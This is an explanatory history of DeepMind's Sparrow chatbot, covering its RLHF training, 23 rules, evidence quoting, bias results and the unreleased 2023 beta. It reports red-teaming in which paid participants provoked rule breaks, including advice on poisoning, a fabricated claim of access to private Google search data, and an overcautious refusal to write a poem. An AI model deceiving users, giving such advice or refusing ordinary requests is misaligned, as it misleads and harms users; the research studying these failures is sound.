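# DeepMind's Sparrow chatbot, its unreleased 2023 beta and the merger with Google Brain

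## DeepMind, Google Brain and their chatbots before ChatGPT

Sparrow is a chatbot that DeepMind, the London AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, described in a research paper in September 2022. It could search the web and show the evidence behind its answers. About two months later OpenAI, a competitor, released ChatGPT, which at that time could do neither and which became famous within weeks. In January 2023 Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, said that the laboratory was considering a private beta of Sparrow, a test release for invited users, that year, according to The Independent's *DeepMind's AI chatbot can do things that ChatGPT cannot, CEO claims* (2023). The beta never appeared. Google released a different chatbot, Bard, and in April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the group's other large AI laboratory, to build the Gemini family of models. The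 reasons lie partly in what the two laboratories were before ChatGPT and in what each had built but not released.

### How a language model becomes a chatbot

Every chatbot in this history is built on a large language model. *In conversation with AI* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) describes such a model as a system that learns from a vast body of text to predict and produce more of it. Given a passage, the model estimates how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is. Software picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the procedure. This procedure alone doesn't make the model useful to talk to. For example, if questions in its training text tend to come in lists, it may well answer a question with another question.

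The simplest way to improve a chatbot's behaviour is to add a prompt, which leaves the model itself unchanged. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) started this way in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, the paper that introduced Sparrow. They wrote a sample conversation between a "User" and a well-behaved "Agent", placed it before the real user's message, and had the model write the Agent's next line.

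Post-training goes further and changes the model. Developers can write examples of good replies and train the model to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. But nobody can write down in full what makes a reply good. In VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*, Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind safety researcher and Sparrow co-author, contrasted conversation with the task of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A predicted shape is either right or wrong, but in conversation, he said, "there will be no full definition of success".

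People can often tell which of two replies is better even when they can't define "better", and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses that ability. It has three steps.

1. Collect comparisons. People read a conversation with several candidate replies and pick the one they like best.
2. Fit a preference model. This is a second model, which reads a reply and gives it a score. Developers adjust it until the replies that people picked tend to score higher than the ones they passed over.
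3. Train the chatbot against the preference model. The chatbot writes replies, the preference model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

In the second step, the predicted probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is usually 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)), where *a* and *b* are the replies' scores. Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Nobody has to read the replies in the third step, so developers can use a limited number of human judgements to guide a very large amount of practice. Afterwards they can collect new comparisons on the improved chatbot and repeat the process.

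Human raters are the weak point of this method, because a preference model learns what they approved of, which is not always what was true. A chatbot trained against that model will pick up the same mistakes. Glaese and colleagues state that human supervision works only when the people are well informed and motivated, and when the data collection can withstand their errors. Much of what was new in Sparrow was an attempt to meet these conditions. Raters checked written rules one at a time and could see web evidence beside a reply.

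### Two laboratories with one owner

DeepMind was founded in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for about $500 million. Hassabis told Time magazine in January 2023 that he had turned down a bigger offer from Facebook, in part because Google was willing to accept DeepMind's ethical "red lines". The forum post *Linkpost TIME article DeepMind's CEO helped take AI* reproduces this and other long passages of the interview. By 2022 DeepMind was a subsidiary of Alphabet rather than a department of Google. Until the end of that year, Alphabet reported DeepMind's results under "Other Bets", its segment for ventures outside Google's main business, according to Alphabet's *An update on certain reporting and disclosure topics* (2023).

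DeepMind built its reputation on science. In the summer of 2022 it announced that AlphaFold had predicted the structures of nearly all known proteins, and it was applying similar methods to nuclear fusion, according to Time's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution* (2023). The Decoder's *Google may use Deepmind's Sparrow as ChatGPT competitor* described the talk of a Sparrow beta as notable because DeepMind had until then worked mainly as a research institute, while Google turned its technology into consumer products.

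Google Brain was a team inside Google Research, the research division of Google proper. Jeff Dean, one of its founders, led Google's research. Noam Shazeer, a longtime Brain engineer, had helped to develop the Transformer, the type of AI model on which ChatGPT and its competitors depend. Observers saw Brain and DeepMind as rivals for attention and resources, with DeepMind usually the more inclined to long-term research, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google has merged its DeepMind subsidiary with Google Research's Brain division*. (Hassabis and Dean both took senior posts in the merged unit. In August 2026 Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman, and Dean was leaving to start a company, as Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported.)

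The Sparrow paper gives a small sign of the distance between DeepMind and Google Brain. All of its authors listed DeepMind as their affiliation, and it compares Sparrow with Google's chatbot LaMDA in the same paragraph, and in the same tone, as with chatbots from outside companies. This is normal in academic papers, but a reader could not have guessed from the comparison that DeepMind and Google were related companies.

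DeepMind's founders negotiated with Google for years over a new legal structure that would give them more independence, but in late April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that the talks were over. Parmy Olson of the Wall Street Journal broke the story the following month, and The Verge Today summarized it in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. The founders had proposed, among other things, giving DeepMind the same legal structure as a nonprofit, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. Google replied that this made no sense after all the money it had put in. DeepMind had lost £477 million in 2019 alone.

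Olson relied on unnamed people who knew the plans, but nobody involved seems to have contradicted the story. DeepMind acknowledged at the time that it had "discussed and explored different structures" within Alphabet, and stressed its "operational autonomy". Hassabis did not deny the attempt when Time raised it in 2023, though he played down any suggestion that the existing structure worried him.

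Ethical review was similarly ambiguous. At the time of the purchase, Google had promised an ethics board. Nine years later, Hassabis would not confirm to Time that it existed, saying the matter was "all confidential". DeepMind did have an internal Institutional Review Committee, with members from all parts of the company. Its chair was Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, and it referred disagreements to DeepMind's own executives. As an example of such a review, Hassabis said that DeepMind's ethics board debated in early 2022 whether to publish Chinchilla, a study showing that many leading language models had been trained inefficiently and how to get more capability from the same computing power. The concern was that less careful companies would use the method. DeepMind published the study anyway, partly because, as Hassabis put it, "we weren't the only people to know". Chinchilla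 was also the name of the language model on which Sparrow ran.

According to Olson, Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, whose members were mostly senior Google executives, stood above this committee and was to oversee DeepMind's future work after the talks failed. Time asked Ibrahim what would happen if DeepMind's leaders and Alphabet's disagreed, or if someone crossed a red line. "We haven't had that issue yet," she answered, according to *Linkpost TIME article DeepMind's CEO helped take AI*. Neither company has disclosed any legal power that would let DeepMind refuse its parent. So DeepMind had considerable freedom to choose and review its research, but that freedom depended on the consent of Alphabet, which had just declined to make it permanent.

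### Meena and LaMDA

Google's own chatbots have a longer history than Sparrow, with more disputes. The fullest account is Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report from March 2023. Google had been experimenting with chatbots since 2013, when it hired the computer scientist Ray Kurzweil. He worked on several, including Danielle, which he based on a novel he was writing. The work that led to Bard began around 2018 with Meena, a side project of the YouTube engineer Daniel De Freitas, who wanted a program that could mimic human conversation more closely than earlier ones had.

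Google kept Meena to itself for some time. Some employees had in mind Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users goaded it into expressing support for Hitler. Google first described Meena publicly in a 2020 research paper, which reported that the company had trained it on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. The team wanted to let people use Meena, at least in the limited way OpenAI had let researchers use a version of GPT-2. Google's leaders refused and, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until 2020, said that Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had announced those principles in 2018, the year employees revolted over a Pentagon contract to identify potential drone targets.

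Shazeer then joined from Google Brain. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA, for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. From 2020 De Freitas and Shazeer also looked for a way to put it into Google Assistant, the voice software that more than 500 million people used every month. The Assistant team ran experiments, but executives did not go ahead with a public demonstration. Google instead played two prerecorded conversations at its annual conference in May 2021, in which LaMDA answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper airplane.

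It was an awkward time for any launch. In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher at Google, said the company had fired her after she refused to retract a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. De Freitas and Shazeer lost patience during 2021. Pichai personally asked them to stay but did not promise a release, and they left late that year to found Character Technologies, whose chatbots play famous people and stock characters.

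Blake Lemoine, then an engineer at Google, says the company again considered a release, for its May 2022 conference, but backed out when his conclusions about LaMDA began to cause trouble internally. Google later fired him for publishing his conversations with LaMDA and declaring it sentient. He is not a neutral source on why Google backed out, and the company has said only that his concerns had no merit and that he broke its policies on employment and data security.

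Most of this story comes from former employees and from unnamed people who heard the arguments. De Freitas and Shazeer declined to speak to the Journal. A Google spokesman confirmed that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases "for various reasons over the years", but argued that a research prototype is far from a product that people can safely use every day. That argument has some support, since people who used tools built on LaMDA said it sometimes invented restaurants when they asked for recommendations.

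Google gave the public limited access to LaMDA in 2022. At its May conference it announced AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying out experimental systems. Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot* reported that Google began admitting people from a waiting list in late August, starting with small groups of Android users in the United States. Users could interact with LaMDA only through three guided demonstrations. In one, the user named a place and LaMDA suggested ways to imagine it. In another, LaMDA broke a goal into smaller tasks. The third was the only one that resembled open conversation, but its subject was dogs, and *Google Launches AI Test Kitchen for LaMDA Conversational AI* (2022) notes that LaMDA would keep to that subject.

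Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later became head of Microsoft's AI business, called LaMDA "ChatGPT before ChatGPT" (ITPro, *'LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT'*). This is fair as a judgement on timing and fluency, but the two were trained differently. Google's researchers had people label LaMDA's replies one by one against quality and safety standards, then used the labels for supervised learning and for ranking candidate replies. As Glaese and colleagues point out, they did not have people choose between replies or use reinforcement learning. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for ChatGPT, and the Alphabet chatbot closest to it in method was DeepMind's Sparrow.

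### Sparrow in September 2022

Access to Sparrow was also more restricted than access to LaMDA. A few Android users could talk to LaMDA about dogs, but the outsiders who talked to Sparrow were paid participants in DeepMind's studies, some of whom were asked to trick it into breaking its rules. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), the announcement of 22 September, called Sparrow "a research model and proof of concept". It worked only in English. Its 23 rules covered such things as threats, stereotypes, financial advice and pretending to be human. They were a first draft, and Glaese and colleagues said they would need substantial expansion before real-world use.

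Irving told VentureBeat that DeepMind had not deployed Sparrow because "it has a lot of biases and flaws of other types". He added that DeepMind's researchers could not be the only people to decide Sparrow's rules. He saw talking to humans more as a long-run tool for making AI safe than as a service to sell. Asked whether Sparrow might end up in a general assistant like Alexa or in something more specialised, he declined to guess, saying "We're not close to there."

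## How Sparrow was trained and how well it performed

Sparrow's method of quoting evidence came from GopherCite, a DeepMind system that answered single questions and could not hold a conversation. Eight of GopherCite's eleven authors went on to work on Sparrow. Six months before the Sparrow paper, they knew how much quotation helps and where it fails.

### GopherCite

Language models state invented facts as fluently as true ones, and a user can tell them apart only by checking. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) tried to make checking quick with a model called GopherCite. It was based on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Software sent the user's question to Google Search and gave the model text from the resulting pages. The model then wrote an answer, the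 title of a page and a quotation from it. As the model wrote the quotation, the software allowed only words that matched the page exactly, so the model couldn't invent a quotation, though it could still choose an irrelevant or misleading one.

The researchers trained GopherCite with RLHF, using 33,242 pairs of answers that paid raters had compared. Raters also applied two tests that DeepMind used again in the Sparrow study. An answer was "plausible" if it was a reasonable, on-topic reply, and "supported" if the quotation was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. Neither test requires outside research, so both are easy to apply, but an answer can pass both and still be false.

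GopherCite's best version gave plausible and supported answers to 80% of 115 questions that people had typed into Google, and to 67% of 121 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers then let the system reply "I don't know" whenever the preference model's score for its answer fell below a threshold. With the threshold set so that it attempted 70% of the questions, its success rate on those rose above 90% for the Google questions and above 80% for the Reddit ones. Both samples were small and rather favourable. For example, the researchers kept only Reddit questions whose top answer contained a link, which they acknowledged favours well-posed questions that a source can settle.

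GopherCite did much worse on TruthfulQA, a test whose questions invite popular misconceptions. Raters found its answers plausible and supported 59% of the time, but truthful and informative only 22% of the time. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Part of the problem was that GopherCite had to support its answers with quotations, and hardly any web page states that energy drinks don't make people grow wings. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues suggested dialogue as a remedy in *GopherCite* (2022), DeepMind's post about the system, because a conversational model could ask whether the user wants the literal truth or the advertising claim.

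### Prompting, searching and quoting

Sparrow was built on Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher. Glaese and colleagues started with the sample conversation described earlier, in which a well-behaved assistant declines to give political opinions and sends a user with a tingling leg to a doctor. To add search, they added two speakers to the conversation, one for search queries and one for search results. A reply with evidence takes four steps.

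1. The model reads the conversation and writes the next line for the search-query speaker. If the user has asked for the tallest building in the EU, this might be "tallest building in the EU".
2. Ordinary software sends the query to Google and cuts a passage of up to 500 characters from a page it finds. The passage becomes the search-results speaker's line.
3. The model writes Sparrow's reply with the passage in view: the Varso Tower in Warsaw, 310 metres.
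4. The interface displays the passage and the page's title next to the reply.

GopherCite had passed the user's question to Google unchanged. Sparrow wrote its own queries, so it could handle follow-up questions. In one conversation, a user asked about the current expedition to the International Space Station and then, "What do they do up there?" That sentence alone would have been a poor search query, but Sparrow found a page about an astronaut's daily routine. Sparrow's sources had to be shorter, though, because Chinchilla could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and the prompt, the whole conversation and the evidence had to fit within that limit.

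Prompting alone was enough to produce a working chatbot with citations, the feature Hassabis mentioned in January 2023. The rest of the work went into improving its answers and making its rules harder to break, both of which required many human judgements.

### Comparisons, rules and attempts to break them

In the comparison task, raters read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several possible next lines. Their choice became part of the conversation, and the task continued. Most comparisons offered four replies, two with evidence and two without, so raters were also judging whether evidence was worth showing. Before choosing, they answered questions including whether the AI should search at all and whether each reply with evidence was plausible and supported. The model also wrote the user's lines, and raters chose among those in the same way.

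Glaese and colleagues also wrote 23 rules and collected separate judgements on them, because a single overall preference can hide specific problems. For example, a rater may well like a confident diagnosis with a link to a health website, even though a chatbot should not give diagnoses. The table groups the rules and totals the ratings used to train the rule model.

| Category | What the rules require | Ratings |
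|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | No stereotypes and no microaggressions (subtle expressions of bias) | 1,061 |
| Hate and harassment | No threats, sexual aggression, insults, attacks on someone's identity, or other hate or harassment | 2,449 |
| Posing as human | No claims to a body, a human life story, or feelings and opinions, and no relationship with the user | 11,904 |
| Misinformation | Only plausible statements, no assumptions about the user, no claims of real-world actions, no medical, legal or financial advice, no conspiracy theories | 7,564 |
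| General harm | No statements that could be considered harmful | 955 |
| Helpfulness | Make sense, stay on topic, address the user's questions, avoid needless repetition | 3,589 |

The researchers based the helpfulness rules on failures they saw in the prompted model. The model rarely said anything harmful unless a user provoked it, so this approach did not work for the harm rules. For those, they took likely harms from earlier studies, consulted an in-house lawyer on the three advice rules, and then looked for failures.

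DeepMind used adversarial probing to test whether Sparrow followed its rules. Each participant saw one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then rated whether it had on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow".

The main novelty was giving people one narrow rule at a time. Earlier in 2022, the AI company Anthropic had trained an assistant on broad judgements of helpfulness and harm, using a single preference model. To test the narrower approach, Glaese and colleagues asked participants to make the prompted model break a specific rule in 538 dialogues and a general rule against harm in another 540. Two other raters then checked every dialogue against all the rules. Participants given a specific rule were more likely to get the model to break it, especially for rules like the one on financial advice, which few people think of when told to look for harm. Raters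 also agreed more about specific rules. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.53 on whether a dialogue broke any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it was harmful in general.

Specific rules also made classifiers more accurate. The researchers trained one model to judge whether a dialogue broke a specific rule and another to judge only whether it was safe or unsafe. Given one dialogue that broke a rule and one that didn't, the rule-specific model would rank them correctly about 85% of the time and the general model 77%. With half the training data, the rule-specific model still reached 81%, better than the general model with all of it.

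The general rule covered some harms that the specific rules missed. An author confirmed such harms in 19 of 566 dialogues that targeted the general rule. In five of these, the chatbot gave advice on killing or poisoning people. In another, it pretended to have access to private Google data and told a user who suspected an affair that the user's husband had searched for "my wife is crazy".

### How much human labelling this took

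Glaese and colleagues collected about 49,900 comparisons for Sparrow and reused 23,400 from GopherCite. They also collected 14,576 adversarial dialogues, and the rule model used about 27,500 ratings of individual rules. They do not report a total number of participants.

The raters came from an online crowdsourcing platform. All lived in the UK, spoke English as their first language and had at least an undergraduate degree, and 81% were white. Each completed a tutorial of five to ten examples. For the comparison and rule-rating tasks, the researchers kept data only from people who passed at least 75% of the comprehension checks. Even so, when raters chose among three replies, they agreed on the best one only 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for random choice. Any single label is therefore noisy, though averages over many raters can still be informative.

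Some of the work was unpleasant, and participants could skip a rule or a task without penalty. In 12 of 533 surveys after probing tasks, participants reported a worse effect on their well-being than from similar tasks without harmful language. The low number surprised the researchers, because 62% of raters in an earlier study of toxic language had reported a larger negative effect than from other labelling. Out of caution, the researchers limited how much data they collected on the most sensitive subjects, so the rules against stereotypes and microaggressions together received about 4% of the ratings, compared with 43% for the four rules against posing as human.

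### Combining preferences with rules

The researchers used these labels to retrain copies of Chinchilla as two kinds of model. The preference model scores replies, as in ordinary RLHF. The rule model takes a conversation and the text of one rule as input, and estimates the probability that Sparrow followed the rule. Because the rule is part of the input, one model works for all 23 rules. To save memory, the researchers retrained only the top 16 of Chinchilla's 80 layers, so that the chatbot and these models could share the other 64.

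Sparrow used both kinds of model each time it answered. It first drafted eight replies: four without searching, and four that each drew on a different search result. The software then scored all eight and showed the user the winner. This is called reranking, and it also settled whether the user would see evidence. Glaese and colleagues give the score as

R_rerank = [e^(R_pr) / (e^(R_pr) + e^(AVG(R_pr)))] × (R_rule1 × R_rule2 × … × R_rulen)^(1/n)

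R_pr is the reply's preference score, and AVG(R_pr) is the average preference score on held-out examples. The fraction in square brackets is the predicted probability that a rater would prefer this reply to an average one. Each R_rule is the probability that the reply follows a particular one of the n rules. The rest of the formula takes the geometric mean of these probabilities, a kind of average that low values pull down sharply.

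To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the average preference score is 0 and there are only three rules, the last of which forbids medical advice. A user describes a rash. Reply A names a likely cause and recommends a cream, citing a convincing web page. Reply B gives some general information and suggests seeing a doctor.

| Invented example | Preference score | Chance of following each rule | Preference part | Rule part | Final score |
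|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 2 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Reply B | 1 | 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.71 |

Raters would probably prefer A, but B wins because A very likely breaks a rule. The outcome can change with more rules. Suppose there are 23 rules and both replies are certain to follow the other 22. The rule part for A rises to 0.20^(1/23), or 0.93, and A wins by 0.82 to 0.73. B would win only if the rule model estimated A's chance of obeying the medical rule at about 1% or less. Averaging over a long list of rules dilutes the effect of a single serious violation, which is a weakness in a formula meant to work with more rules over time.

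Reranking makes every answer more expensive, since the system writes eight replies to show one. Reinforcement learning moves the cost into training. For each of Sparrow's own lines, the reward was

reward = preference score + average rule score − length penalty − penalty for bad formatting

with the preference and rule scores rescaled so that neither swamps the other. Before this stage, the researchers had fine-tuned the model on replies that raters preferred and that broke no rules. During it, they penalised the model for drifting too far from that starting point, because reinforcement learning can otherwise collapse into repeating one high-scoring reply.

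Some practice conversations began with Reddit questions and others with real dialogues, including adversarial ones, cut off at a random point. The researchers also used Chinchilla to generate hostile questions, for example by prompting it for a list of medical questions to ask an AI. Sparrow also talked to itself, playing both user and assistant for up to 12 lines.

### How good the evidence was

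In its 2022 announcement, DeepMind reported Sparrow's best-known result, that it gave a plausible answer and supported it with evidence 78% of the time when asked a factual question. This is slightly overstated, because the 78% covers only the 220 replies in which Sparrow showed evidence. Sparrow showed evidence for 84% of the questions that raters thought needed it. Multiplying the two rates gives a plausible answer with supporting evidence for about 66% of factual questions. Some of the remaining cases were harmless, such as medical questions that Sparrow rightly declined to answer.

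The paper's figures for other versions help to separate the effects of each component.

| Version of the chatbot | Showed evidence when needed | Evidence supported a plausible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, one reply | 70% | 70% |
| Prompt only, best of eight | 88% | 71% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, one reply | 84% | 57% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, best of eight | 91% | 76% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of two | 87% | 68% |
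| Reinforcement learning, best of eight (Sparrow) | 84% | 78% |

Reranking produced most of the improvement, raising the supervised model from 57% to 76%. Reinforcement learning added two more points, which could easily be chance in samples of this size. Multiplying the two columns puts the supervised model with reranking slightly ahead, at 69%. The evidence for reinforcement learning comes from the other measurements, in which the full system did best both in raters' preferences and in resisting attempts to make it break its rules.

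Sparrow also performed comparably to its larger predecessor, GopherCite. On GopherCite's Reddit questions, raters found 54% of Sparrow's answers plausible and supported, compared with 59% of GopherCite's, a difference well within the margin of error. When raters chose directly between the two, they preferred Sparrow's answers 63% of the time.

Supported answers aren't always true, so Glaese and colleagues ran a smaller test of correctness. Participants held 100 ordinary conversations with Sparrow and 100 with the prompted model without search, and some of the authors checked the claims. They judged 82% of Sparrow's replies true or mostly true, against 63% for the prompted model. Counting only plainly true replies, the figures were 63% and 44%. This is decent evidence that search and training helped, although the authors were grading their own system and the participants weren't trying to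 elicit false answers, which the authors said would be easy to do.

DeepMind's own examples show that Sparrow could make mistakes even when it cited evidence. It avoided GopherCite's mistake about Red Bull and mentioned caffeine instead, but it still said that firemen burn down houses containing controversial books, citing a plot summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. It claimed that many people had swum 100 metres in 7.88 seconds, after misreading a table in which 7.88 was a score out of ten. Asked who had invented IDA, a proposed method for training safe AI, it named the wrong person and cited a history of the International Dyslexia Association. A reader who checked that source would have noticed that something was wrong, which is a large part of the argument for showing sources.

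### How often people could break the rules

When participants tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, they succeeded in 8% of dialogues. DeepMind said the original prompted model broke the rules roughly three times as often. *Google's Rule-Respecting Chatbot*, which summarized the paper after ChatGPT's release, gives the prompted model's rate as 20%, or two and a half times Sparrow's.

The test covered 18 of the 23 rules, leaving out the general harm rule and the four on helpfulness. The 8% rate comes from people who were trying to cause failures, so ordinary users would presumably have seen fewer. But the participants were paid and had limited time, while a public chatbot attracts people who will try for hours and share what works.

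Glaese and colleagues also trained versions without parts of the method. Rewarding the model only for pleasing raters made people like its replies much more, but it also broke more rules. Adding the rule reward and training on hostile conversations each reduced violations. Combining the two worked best, and raters still clearly preferred the resulting model to the prompted one.

The average includes five rules on which training brought no improvement: those against stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. The researchers suggested three reasons. Sparrow often found web pages that seemed to justify a forbidden answer. To protect raters, the researchers had collected less data on these rules. And many of the people who compared replies had never worked with the rules, so they may have unknowingly picked replies that broke them.

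Lack of data doesn't explain the medical and legal advice well, because those two rules had more than 1,000 ratings each, about twice as many as the rule against threats, which is not among the five. Search seems a more likely cause, since the evidence Sparrow found could lead it to break the rules. One user who had been slapped asked how to sue, and Sparrow found legal websites and explained how to claim for emotional distress. In another dialogue, Sparrow repeatedly declined to discuss whether men drive better than women. When the user insisted that women can't park, it found an article with a joking headline and reported that researchers had found men to be "officially better at parking".

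### Social bias

Glaese and colleagues found that their training could worsen what they call distributional harms, which show up only across many answers. For example, a chatbot might hardly ever mention women when people ask about famous scientists. A rule can stop a chatbot from saying that women make bad scientists, but it doesn't prevent this pattern, because no single reply breaks the rule.

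They used tests in which an answer can either fit or contradict a stereotype. One sentence, for example, says that the mechanic told the customer she had fixed the car, and the model must work out who "she" is. The bias score is

s = 2 × (answers that fit the stereotype / all answers that fit or contradict it) − 1

so 0 means an even balance and 1 means that every answer fits the stereotype. On Winogender, a test made of sentences like this one, the score rose from 0.06 for the prompted model to 0.10 after reinforcement learning. A score of 0.10 means that 55% of the answers fit the stereotype. On the harder half of a similar test, Winobias, both models were about 36 percentage points more likely to be right when the right answer was the stereotypical one. Training had not caused that bias, but it hadn't removed it either.

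The clearest change came on BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. For some questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, and the model should say that it doesn't know. Reinforcement learning cut accuracy on these from 87% to 65%, because the model had become more willing to guess. Their average bias score doubled from 0.05 to 0.10, with increases in 10 of 11 categories. This score depends partly on how often the model wrongly gives an answer. Those errors nearly tripled, which is enough to account for the doubling even if the guesses were no more slanted than before.

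These results need some caution because the prompted model at first refused to answer any BBQ question. The researchers had to show the models five worked examples before each question, which is not how people normally use a chatbot. But the direction of the results is plausible, and it is rather awkward for the method, because Sparrow learned to guess on questions with no answer after DeepMind had trained it to be more helpful and less harmful.

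### The authors' limits and reasons for caution

Some of the limits Glaese and colleagues list are technical. Sparrow could use only one passage per answer, whereas LaMDA and OpenAI's experimental WebGPT could use several. It often copied its source word for word. The researchers did not study which sources are trustworthy. They excluded Reddit pages because their test questions came from Reddit, but they did not block other forums. They also borrowed Anthropic's goal of a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant but replaced "honest" with "correct" because their method did not address honesty directly.

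Training had also made Sparrow worse at tasks outside its purpose, although its scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, did not measurably fall. When a user asked for a short rhyming poem about AI, Sparrow replied that it was not creative and could only answer questions. This would have been a serious handicap in a consumer product, and users of ChatGPT were asking for poems a few months later.

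A person can keep only a handful of rules in mind, so no rater in the study judged more than five at once, and the researchers expected to need new designs for hundreds or thousands. Geoffrey Irving told VentureBeat that a longer list would probably need a hierarchy, with general rules above more detailed ones for particular cases. It would also have to work across languages, so that Sparrow did not give different answers in Spanish and English. Eugenio Zuccarelli, a data scientist at CVS Health whom VentureBeat also consulted, doubted that fixed rules could keep up with changing norms and pointed out that people disagree about what is offensive. His second objection is stronger because the raters came from a narrow pool.

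The same training would work as well for a censor's rules as for DeepMind's. DeepMind's researchers said that affected people should help decide the rules and be able to see which ones are in force, but the company had no process for this in 2022.

These flaws would be reason enough not to release Sparrow, but it was also a research project rather than a product. The researchers hypothesised that people will eventually need help from AI to judge the behaviour of AI systems, and that conversation is a natural way to provide it. They chose a chatbot partly to build the experience and tools for this. As an illustration, the paper includes their discussion of an exchange in which a user asked Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend. One researcher thought that Sparrow had wrongly assumed the user's gender, another corrected this, and another then noticed a different flaw that both had missed. If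 Sparrow's designers needed several attempts to judge a few lines of small talk, ordinary raters would need help with anything more difficult. DeepMind's announcement accordingly ended by advertising jobs for research scientists on its Scalable Alignment team.

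## What Hassabis said about a Sparrow beta in early 2023

In September 2022 Geoffrey Irving would not guess what kind of product Sparrow might become. Four months later, technology websites reported that DeepMind would soon release it. DeepMind seems to have announced nothing in between. The public knows about a beta only from interviews with Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, who said very little about it in his own words.

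Time published its profile of Hassabis on 12 January 2023. The Neue Zürcher Zeitung, a Zürich daily, published an interview with him, *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis* (Fulterer, 2023), on 6 February. Axios published *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* on 2 March. The table separates what each outlet quoted from what its reporter wrote.

| Interview | Hassabis's quoted words on a release | The reporter's words |
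|---|---|---|
| Time, 12 January | "private beta"; "It's right to be cautious on that front" | DeepMind is "considering" releasing Sparrow some time in 2023. The delay is for work on features such as citing sources. |
| Neue Zürcher Zeitung, 6 February | "I can't tell you yet"; "We can maybe start with a beta version" | Google's competing chatbot should draw on knowledge Google has collected, and quote sources. |
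| Axios, 2 March | None about Sparrow | Sparrow "will be released more widely sometime this year". DeepMind is developing it to cite references. |

### Time: a beta under consideration

Time's long profile, which is mostly about caution, mentions the beta only in one sentence and a bracketed aside. The word "considering" is the reporter's. Hassabis advised against "moving fast and breaking things" and compared some people in his field to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material. Time did not say when in 2023 the beta might start, how many people DeepMind would invite or how it would choose them.

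The next sentence in the profile says that DeepMind may soon need to change its "calculus". Hassabis was talking about publishing less research, because "freeloaders", including some nation states, were reading other people's findings without contributing any. The sentence is easy to misread as a hint of faster releases.

It is also unclear when Hassabis mentioned the beta. Billy Perrigo, who reported the profile, interviewed him again two years later. In the introduction to that second interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) dates the first to November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. The comparison between Sparrow and ChatGPT therefore can't come from the first interview, so Perrigo either put further questions to DeepMind afterwards or added the comparison himself. The remark about a beta could date from before or after ChatGPT's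 release. If Hassabis made it in November, DeepMind was already thinking about a limited release before ChatGPT put Google under pressure. If he made it in December or January, the beta looks more like a response to a competitor.

### The Zürich interview: which product?

Fulterer met Hassabis in Davos during the World Economic Forum, where Hassabis was collecting a prize. ZHAW's *Global Swiss AI Award presented to Demis Hassabis, CEO of DeepMind* places the ceremony at the forum's 2023 meeting, which ran from 16 to 20 January. So the interview took place about a week after the Time profile appeared and more than two weeks before the Neue Zürcher Zeitung published it. It came out on the day Google announced Bard, which Bove (2023), in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*, described as Google's answer to ChatGPT.

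When Fulterer asked when people could try the competing product, Hassabis said he couldn't tell her yet. He said they were still considering what it must be able to do before it went public. They could "maybe" start with a beta, and he hoped it would be ready soon. His answer was vaguer than the Time profile, which named a year.

Hassabis may not have been talking about Sparrow, whose name does not appear in the interview. Fulterer wrote that it was now up to him and his staff to release Google's competitor to ChatGPT, and that he was not yet allowed to speak openly about it. He did indicate that the chatbot should use a huge database of sorted knowledge that Google had built, and be able to quote sources. Quoting sources fits Sparrow, but the database does not, since the 2022 version took its evidence from ordinary web pages. Hassabis also used "we" loosely, saying that Google and DeepMind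 were both researching such systems and that "we haven't released them".

The English text makes the question harder to answer because it was produced by Google Translate. In it, Hassabis discusses "speech AI" and "voice AI" when he clearly means language models; the German word *Sprache* covers both speech and language. The English also has him saying that the system should be able to quote "sources from Deepmind and Google". A chatbot is unlikely to be designed to cite only its own makers, so the German probably meant that the system from DeepMind and Google should be able to quote sources. That would make it a joint product, though only the original wording could confirm this.

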